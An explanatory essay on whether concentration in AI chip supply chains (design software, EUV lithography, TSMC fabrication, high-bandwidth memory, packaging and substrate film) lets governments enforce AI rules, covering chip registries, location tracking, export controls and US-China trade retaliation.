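# Do chip supply chokepoints make AI rules enforceable, and can supply be rebuilt elsewhere?

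## What is a supply-chain chokepoint, and where are the chokepoints in making AI chips?

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is a Chinese one. The most capable models need tens of thousands of these chips working together. Compute means the computing power used to train or run a model. Making the chips requires software from the United States, machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany, materials from Japan, memory from South Korea and factories in Taiwan. At several steps in production, at most three companies in the world can do the work.

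That concentration means a government with authority over one of those companies can influence who gets advanced chips, and so who builds advanced AI, even where it has no authority over the builders. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, counts control of such bottlenecks as a possible source of structural power for states and corporations, separate from military superiority. Many policy researchers conclude, more specifically, that governments can enforce rules on AI by controlling the few companies that every advanced chip depends on. Whether they are right depends partly on what "chokepoint" and "enforce" mean, and people often use both words loosely.

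### Three tests for a chokepoint

A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint if it passes three tests:

1. Few suppliers: only a handful of companies can perform the step to the standard that buyers need.
2. No substitute: buyers cannot leave the step out or get the same result by another route.
3. Slow entry: a newcomer with plenty of money and a strong motive would still need years to perform it.

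Market share, the number news reports usually give, bears only on the first test, and it is a rough guide even there. It reflects what buyers chose when they had alternatives, but a chokepoint depends on what they could do if the supplier cut them off. Suppose one company sells 80% of the cola in a country. Its rivals already own bottling plants and can come close to its recipe, so shoppers who lost the brand would be drinking something very similar within weeks. A government that controlled the company could do little to restrict the country's cola supply.

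Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends partly on how long the rule is meant to last. A supplier that takes five years to replace is a chokepoint for a two-year emergency measure but hardly one for a permanent ban.

### From design software to data centre

Work on a chip begins with software. An AI chip holds tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, which is too many to place by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout that a factory can make. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate this market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85%, while TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) puts it at 74% for 2024: 32% for Synopsys, 29% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens. The higher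 figure includes Ansys, a simulation-software company that Synopsys bought in 2025, which may explain some of the gap.

Either way there are few suppliers, but it is harder to judge how easily new ones can enter. Univista, the Shanghai company in TrendForce's headline, was five years old, was led by a team from Synopsys and Cadence, and was already preparing to go public. People who leave a company in this business can take their know-how with them. Software is also the one product in the chain that anyone can copy at almost no cost, so it is hard to make a ban on selling it effective.

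Nvidia leads the next stage, chip design. It owns no factories, so other companies make the chips it designs. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, described the H100 as the industry standard when it was Nvidia's newest chip. However, AMD sells competing processors, and Google designs its own with help from Broadcom. Switching to them takes time, mostly to rewrite software, and for some buyers this is prohibitive. Still, Nvidia is less of a chokepoint than its fame suggests. But Nvidia and its rivals depend on the same manufacturer. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the customers behind demand for advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

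A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects an image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch, deposit, polish and measure. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced work use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which required engineers to redesign almost everything. A laser strikes 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce this light, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* Air absorbs EUV light, so its whole path is in a vacuum, where extremely smooth mirrors steer it.

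EUV machines are the clearest chokepoint in the chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is their only maker. In DUV it competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon, and China's SMEE has tools for much coarser 90 nm chips. ASML depends on German suppliers that are nearly as hard to replace, Zeiss for the optics and Trumpf for the lasers. EUV took more than twenty years to get from concept to commercial use. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that customers want more than that and that ASML has warned it cannot keep up. A newcomer would struggle to expand faster than the one company that already knows how to build the machines.

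DUV machines can partly substitute for EUV. They still print most of the layers in every advanced chip; Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that even TSMC's 3 nm chips need EUV for only a handful of layers, and that ASML sold 131 immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, in 2025. A chipmaker without EUV can expose the same layer several times with DUV, though this takes longer and spoils more chips. A control that covered only EUV would therefore leave chipmakers a usable, if inferior, alternative.

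A fab's other machines are easier to replace than ASML's EUV lithography machines, which have no rival. In TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA rank behind ASML, and the same five companies led the year before. But Nikkei Asia found that every chipmaking step except lithography has a Chinese company that could potentially challenge the leaders. The Chinese tools are mostly worse, and chipmakers lose output by using them.

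Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres. The number once described the size of features on the chip but is now a label. Chips made at 3 nm are denser and more efficient than those made at 5 nm, which in turn improve on those made at 7 nm. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from nodes of 7 nm and below (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

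TSMC's dominance depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, gives it 75% of contract chipmaking in that quarter, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. TrendForce's separate count for the second quarter is 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng expects only 44% for 2026, in a wider market that includes companies making chips of their own design. None of these figures isolates AI chips, for which only the advanced nodes matter. TSMC also has competitors at the most advanced node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did.

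The case for calling TSMC a chokepoint depends on how many advanced chips it can make. Zeng puts TSMC's target for 3 nm chips alone at 165,000 wafers a month. Samsung is still trying to raise its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and TechInsights reports a shortage of leading-edge capacity across the industry. A small customer that lost access to TSMC might find another factory, but a customer the size of Nvidia could not, for some years at least.

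The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips on a base chip that connects them to the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor and has far more connections than ordinary memory. Three companies supply practically all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, their shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The brokerage Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

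The chokepoint in HBM is the three suppliers as a group, so restricting supply takes the cooperation of two South Korean companies and an American one. A government that had built a policy on SK hynix alone in mid-2025 would have lost much of its leverage within about a year, while a policy covering all three would have lost none.

New companies can enter the memory market, but slowly. China's CXMT raised its share of DRAM, the ordinary memory on which HBM is based, from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, then slipped to 9% in the third quarter. Counterpoint's table does not list it as an HBM supplier. The established makers cannot respond quickly to demand either. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports, using Counterpoint's figures, that third-quarter DRAM revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. Most of the large new fabs will not open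 until 2028.

Packaging joins the processor to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint and identifies it as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. A bottleneck is whatever is scarcest at the moment, and TSMC can relieve it by building more capacity; Zeng gives its target as 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month. But expansion at TSMC does not reduce the dependence on TSMC that makes CoWoS a chokepoint.

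An AI chip sits on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board with insulating film between its layers. The film makes up little of the chip's cost, and almost all of it comes from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. TrendForce (2026) cites a reported share of more than 95% and describes plans for another plant, with construction to begin in 2028 and production in 2032. In August 2026 Ajinomoto began directing its limited supply towards AI and other high-end products, according to Song (2026). The film has few suppliers and its production is slow to expand, but buyers may be able to substitute another film. Sekisui Chemical sells a rival and says that major substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted it, according to QYResearch's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*. If that film works in the most demanding products and Sekisui can make enough of it, Ajinomoto has less control over supply than its reported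 share implies. For now, Ajinomoto's film meets the three tests better than Nvidia does, though it earns a tiny fraction of the revenue.

Finally, companies mount the finished chips in servers, along with general-purpose processors, ordinary memory and networking equipment, and install the servers in data centres that supply power and cooling. Many firms can do this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the most computing power outside China, but many others have built data centres for AI, so this step has too many suppliers to be a chokepoint.

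### What enforcing a rule involves

People differ on which rules they want to enforce through these chokepoints. Domestic rules on AI developers apply to companies within a state's jurisdiction. Many of them use a training compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a state regulates or bans a training run. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how go to certain places or users. The United States, for instance, bars ASML from sending immersion DUV machines or anything more advanced to China without a licence, since US controls can extend to foreign companies' products. International limits on AI development would be agreements among states to cap or forbid certain kinds of training worldwide, though no binding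 limit of this kind exists.

Enforcing any of these takes four separate abilities. If a dealer legally buys a thousand AI servers and resells them to a forbidden customer, the authorities must first detect the breach, which means learning that the servers are no longer where they should be. They must identify who did it, whether the dealer, a freight company, the final buyer, or all of them. They must deny the means to continue, by stopping the next shipment or cutting off spare parts and repairs. And they must punish those responsible with fines, prison or exclusion from future trade, severely enough to deter other dealers.

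A state can have one of these abilities without the others. It may know exactly which foreign company holds the servers but have no court with jurisdiction over it. It may also refuse every sale to a country, denying thousands of buyers the means to break a rule, without detecting a single breach. Controlling a chokepoint primarily lets a state deny those means. Whether it also helps the state detect breaches, identify violators and punish them depends on what records suppliers keep and what they are willing to do with them.

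Which ability is scarcest depends on the kind of rule. A government that regulates its own developers already has police and courts, and mostly needs to know who is training what. Export controls have to rely more on denial, because offenders are often abroad and out of reach of punishment. An international limit has no police or court above the parties. It would also bind the countries where the chokepoint companies are based, so a state with the means of denial could itself break the agreement.

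## Why would concentrated chip supply make AI rules easier to enforce?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for regulating AI through chips, which would let governments act before harm occurs instead of punishing the people who cause it, as they usually do with products. It argues that the most capable AI models take an enormous amount of compute to train, and that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than anything else that goes into a model. Because only a few companies can make the chips that provide this compute, it concludes that a regulator can reach a great many AI developers, including some it could never prosecute, by giving orders to those companies.

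Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect bias towards AI developers. The argument does not obviously serve OpenAI's interests, since OpenAI is among the few companies the rules would bind, though rules that burden newcomers can help an established firm.

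It makes sense to enforce rules during training, rather than wait until someone misuses a model, because training takes far more hardware than use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a copy runs on a few. Only a small number of sites in the world are large enough to train such a model. Once it is trained, anyone who buys, downloads or steals a copy can run it almost anywhere.

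### Why compute, rather than data or talent

Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million. Chips improved, but computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of between 35 and 90. Most of the rest came from developers spending more, mainly on larger clusters of chips. They had good reason to, because researchers have found that a model's errors on its training task fall smoothly as compute increases. This pattern, known as a scaling law, predicts particular skills less reliably, so the compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

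Clusters of that size are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. A large data centre can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a power supply. A determined builder could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

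A developer might instead split a training run among many small sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest was small by the standards of leading systems, with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends that governments register clusters above a set amount of compute or memory, and back this up with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Splitting the run hides the site, but the developer still has to obtain the chips. If the technique improves, monitoring chip sales will therefore matter more, and monitoring large buildings will matter less.

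Compute is also easy to withhold. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and whoever has it can cut off everyone else by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to control because they can't be withdrawn once published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Trained models are nearly as hard to control. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly released models, the numbers that training produces, at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

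Finally, compute can be measured in units that lawmakers can write into rules. At the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order, would occupy about 43,000 H100s for 90 days, and an inspector can count those chips. Nobody has a comparable unit for a research team's talent, and tracking researchers as closely as chips would conflict with their civil liberties.

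Controls on AI chips would be of limited use if hundreds of companies made the chips. Sastry and colleagues compare EUV machines, which have only one manufacturer, with the civilian goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group that could also help to make weapons, which each have between 6 and 59. The group is a club of states that coordinates controls on nuclear trade.

### Seeing and cutting off

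Control of a company that everyone depends on can give a state two powers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes them in global finance and the internet, where most traffic passes through a few hubs. The panopticon effect is the ability to see what passes through a hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub, a narrower idea than a chokepoint in a supply chain. To use either power, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise it.

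Governments can use SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, both to gather information and to cut banks off. In 2016 it handled more than 6.5 billion messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. By reading the messages, a government can learn who is paying whom, and by expelling a bank, it can make international payments very hard for that bank. Working with its European allies, the United States has done both. On the internet it has had only the first power, because it could oblige the companies at the hubs to hand over information but had no institutions through which to demand that they cut other countries off.

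Chip suppliers have strong power to cut off buyers but little ability to see how their chips are used. A bank sends a message through SWIFT every time it moves money, whereas an AI chip leaves TSMC once and then runs for years in someone else's building. TSMC can record that it made the chip and for which customer, but it learns nothing about the models the chip later trains. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are closer to SWIFT's position because customers return to them for every job, but a developer with enough chips of its own doesn't need them.

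### One rule, three places to enforce it

A group of governments could require every new AI chip to be registered, and several proposals include a version of this rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, as the first step in an international agreement on chips, unique identifiers and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report their output and sales to an international body, which would check the reports through regular and surprise audits. Officials could collect the information at three places.

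| Place | Parties to watch | What they can record | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs | Fewer than 20 factories, belonging to a few companies | The design, the number made and the company that ordered them | Who will end up with the chips |
| Server makers and resellers | Many companies in many countries, with new ones appearing | Which chips went into which server, and who bought it | Whether the buyer passed it on |
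| Data centres | An unknown number of sites, though five companies own most of the compute | Which chips are running, and who is renting them | Chips at sites that nobody has declared |

The fab count comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Fabs are the best place to start a record because every chip is made in one. Their owners could still make unregistered "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, and suggest instruments on the production line and checks on purchases of materials. Deliveries from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would provide another check. If they delivered enough stacks for a million processors and the registry showed 800,000, the difference would need to be explained. The registry need not cover ordinary electronics. In 2022, data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1% of all chips made at 7 nm or below.

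Server makers and resellers are the hardest to monitor. A reseller needs little more than a warehouse and a bank account, so it can easily open and close. But without reports from both groups, the registry couldn't track chips between the fab and the data centre. If a reseller records buying 1,000 chips and its customers' data centres declare only 800, there may have been a breach, and regulators can start by questioning the last recorded holder of the missing 200.

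Ownership of the AI chips in data centres is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The other owners still had more than 4 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power), enough on paper for about a hundred simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That figure is their 29% share of a world stock that had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

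Whether to monitor data centres or track chips depends on who might cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring data centres may be sufficient for domestic regulation, where the parties are not very hostile to each other. It favours tracking chips from production onward for agreements between rival states, which could build data centres in secret or split training among small ones.

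A bill before the US Congress would use a chip designer to help track chips after they are sold. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are, through inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. A signal's travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, it cannot be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according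 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, one company could make most new AI chips traceable, and the obstacle is more political than technical.

### Which rules gain, and which do not

Concentrated supply makes a rule easier to enforce when breaking the rule takes many chips that the offender does not already have. Limits on very large training runs are a good example. A company that wants to secretly exceed a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has to get tens of thousands of chips, and nearly every source depends on the same few suppliers. Concentrated supply helps at least as much with chip registration, which regulates the chips themselves, and with export controls on chips, which work by blocking sales.

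Concentrated chip supply can also help governments enforce rules on large AI services. Serving a popular model to millions of people takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, so a government could require a licence for access to those chips. This would not cover someone running a single copy for private use.

Control of chip supply does little to enforce rules on small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. About 43 H100s could do that many in 90 days, and a purchase that small would not attract attention. The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help to design weapons. Control of TSMC will not help a government find people who break a rule like that. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) acknowledge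 this limit in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, and recommend governing compute for risks that come from a small number of compute-intensive models.

Chip controls are even less effective for models whose weights are already public. After Meta released Llama 2 Chat, researchers removed its safety training with one graphics processor and $200. Restricting future chip sales could not have stopped them, nor could it retrieve copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

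Concentrated chip supply does almost nothing to help enforce labelling rules, which require AI-generated pictures or text to carry a mark, because a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could already run on a phone in 2023. It helps only slightly more with liability. A court needs evidence of harm and a defendant before it can award damages, and a register of chips provides neither. The one exception is when investigators can trace an output to a particular model on rented chips, because the cloud company's records may then show who was running it.

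Concentrated chip supply therefore does little to help enforce much of everyday AI regulation. It helps most with rules for the largest dangers, which a government would want to prevent because nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. Even these rules become harder to enforce as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

### What control over supply leaves out

A regulator can know where every chip is without knowing what any of them is computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also finds that the top developers do not use a lot of the world's AI compute. A list of owners would therefore be a poor guide to who is training what, and a forbidden training run could take place on registered chips.

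The usual reply is that data-centre operators can monitor how chips are used. They already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they can see power use and network traffic without reading anyone's data. They can also see differences between training and everyday use, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored on site. In tests that Ansari describes, classifiers using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tried the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

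A meter built into the chip would be harder to cheat. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari quotes an estimate that a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing it would take another four years to spread widely. Concentrated supply would help, because a few designers could put the meter into most new chips. For now, the reply is convincing for domestic rules and cloud companies that cooperate, but much weaker for a government that runs its own data centres and wants to break the rules.

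Chips already sold are another problem, because they keep working even if manufacturers refuse to make new ones, and they will not appear in a registry that starts in 2027. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers it "considerably easier" to track new production, and to keep the supply chain concentrated, than to track chips that companies have already sold and distributed. Inspectors can start with the small number of fabs that make new chips, but they have no similar place to start looking for existing ones. Smuggled chips may have left no formal records. Some chips may sit in military data centres that no government will open to foreigners, and states that expect a ban may stockpile more before it begins. Under an international limit, each state would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, which is difficult even for an honest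 state.

Two facts make this less discouraging. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which are comparatively easy to find. Old chips also lose importance quickly. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100, the standard only a few years earlier, brought in less than 10%.

How reassuring the second fact is depends on the purpose of the rule. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, a fixed stock of ageing H100s in China matters less each year. If governments want to prevent anyone from training a model above some level of danger, the absolute number of untracked chips matters, as Barnett notes, and growth in the legal stock does not reduce it. Barnett therefore recommends that the next generation of chips report their location, and that small buyers get remote access to chips in large data centres instead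 of chips of their own. These measures would keep the problem from growing but would not find the chips that have already disappeared.

The hardest objection to answer is that withholding chips cannot enforce a rule against the states and firms that control the supply. The United States can keep Nvidia's chips from a Chinese laboratory, but a Chinese regulator has no comparable power over an American one. Farrell and Newman's account implies this imbalance, since only states with authority over a hub can exploit it.

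If a government wants to act, it can enforce domestic rules through its own police and courts instead of a chokepoint, and it can inspect five big owners of data centres more easily than five hundred small ones. But a few large firms can also lobby more effectively, and Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to turn such controls to their own advantage. The chip industry has publicly opposed location tracking, which suggests that governments can't assume it will help.

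Some researchers hope to use hardware to hold strong states to international limits. Chips could be designed not to start a very large training run until every party to an agreement had approved it with a cryptographic key, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. Ansari rates the idea as speculative and finds no prototype. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes safeguards built into chips in its plan, but the final stage is to withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agreement, which again puts the pressure on countries that lack their own supply.

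A simpler restraint on the United States already exists, because no country holds every chokepoint. If it broke its word, it could in principle lose its supply of Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips. But its existing data centres would keep running, and the threat would deter it only if those governments were prepared to defy Washington.

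## Who holds the chokepoints, and will they keep using them together?

The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments all have authority over companies that advanced chipmakers can hardly do without, but the US government has decided most of what those companies may not sell. Sometimes it claims authority over a foreign company's products directly, and sometimes it presses the company's own government to pass a similar rule.

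### How US rules reach companies abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC has to answer four questions before it can ship the chip:

1. Did US technology help to make it? The chip counts if it is the direct product of certain US software or know-how, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. Advanced fabs all use American machines, so almost any advanced chip qualifies.
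2. Does the rule list this kind of product? The version for AI covers chips above set levels of performance and the computers that contain them.
3. Does the rule cover this destination or buyer? Some versions apply only to certain companies or countries. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and the US government kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
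4. Does this particular sale need a licence? That depends on where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. A sale to China does need one, and the US government can refuse it.

TSMC obeys the rule even though the chip never touches American soil, because the United States could fine it and stop American companies from sending it machines, software and spare parts. The timeline in *Semiconductors*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, dates the rule's use against Huawei to May 2020. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had been its second-largest customer.

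The rule constrains a company less if it could remove US technology from its products. ASML could not do so quickly, since its EUV light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego. But the rule does not give the US government inspectors in the Netherlands or Taiwan. It needs Dutch customs officers to stop a machine before it leaves the country, because US officials who learn of the shipment later can only punish ASML.

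The United States therefore wanted its allies to adopt their own rules. In 2019, after lobbying by US officials, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer lapse. ASML has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In 2023, under further US pressure, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. That October, the United States claimed authority over shipments of two older immersion models to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024.

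Allied rules matter most where the suppliers are in several countries.

| Step | Governments with direct authority over the main suppliers | Could one of them cut off a buyer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States, and Germany as home of Siemens | The United States nearly could |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | Yes |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands, Japan | No |
| Etching, deposition and measuring tools | United States, Japan | No |
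| Production of advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Not entirely, though Taiwan has most of the capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | No |
| Insulating film for substrates | Japan | Nearly |

When the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, Tokyo Electron and ASML could keep selling to some of the same Chinese fabs until the Japanese and Dutch governments acted the following year. In December 2024 the United States restricted memory without waiting for other governments, using the foreign direct product rule to require licences for sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China by SK hynix and Samsung as well as Micron. The rule gives one government the legal means to restrict supply that it could not otherwise restrict alone, but in practice the United States still needs South Korea and the other governments to tolerate its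 use.

### Washington's changes of course

The controls of October 2022 covered the whole of China rather than particular companies. They restricted tools for advanced fabs and AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower data connections, the A800 and H800, in China. In October 2023 the United States dropped the limit on connections and tightened the limits on computing power, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing power but faster memory, making it more useful for running models than for training them.

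In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Close allies would have had nearly free access, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, would have got almost nothing. In May, after industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026. For the eighteen months between, as Morrison Foerster points out, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

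Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied. Beijing later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

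The H200 followed a similar course on a larger scale. It has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, so it is far better than the H20 for training. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences case by case and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips passing through the country on their way to China. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

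This time Beijing kept most of the chips out. According to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports. Their combined computing power equals roughly 4% of that of all the world's AI chips at the start of the year. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said in mid-November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

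Chinese companies were short of computing power and wanted those chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Beijing seems to have judged that depending on an American supplier was worse than a shortage. The H20 episode may have helped persuade it, because sales that stopped in April and resumed in July could be stopped again. For much of 2026 the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep H200s out of China, which makes the effect of US controls harder to measure.

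### China's own chokepoints

China can also cut off its customers. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them. These metals go into strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. China also produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in some radio and power chips, and more than half of its germanium, which is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors contain little of these metals, but chipmaking machines need motors, magnets and lasers that contain rare earths.

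In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, the day after the US controls on HBM, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. China had used rare earths as leverage in a dispute with Japan in 2010, but the controls since 2023 have been more systematic.

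China's control over rare-earth exports quickly led the US to drop one of its own chip controls. In May 2025 the US government told the three big makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence. It lifted the order about six weeks later, in early July, under a deal in which China was to approve more rare-earth exports.

In October 2025 China went further, adding five more rare earths to its list and claiming authority over goods that companies in other countries make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes that the United States had long used the same method for chips. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. Beijing would have reviewed case by case any sales for making chips at 14 nm or below, so the rule could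 have reached TSMC and its suppliers.

These controls were partly a response to a US rule from the previous month, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned at least half of. Without that rule, a blacklisted company could buy through a subsidiary. In November 2025 the two governments agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year and also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States. The United States cut tariffs and delayed its rule on subsidiaries.

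China won a limited but useful concession. The main US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools stayed in force, but Washington postponed a measure meant to stop evasion. China's retaliation therefore weakened enforcement without removing the main controls. China also gave up less than the word "truce" suggests, since it kept its licensing requirements for the first seven rare earths.

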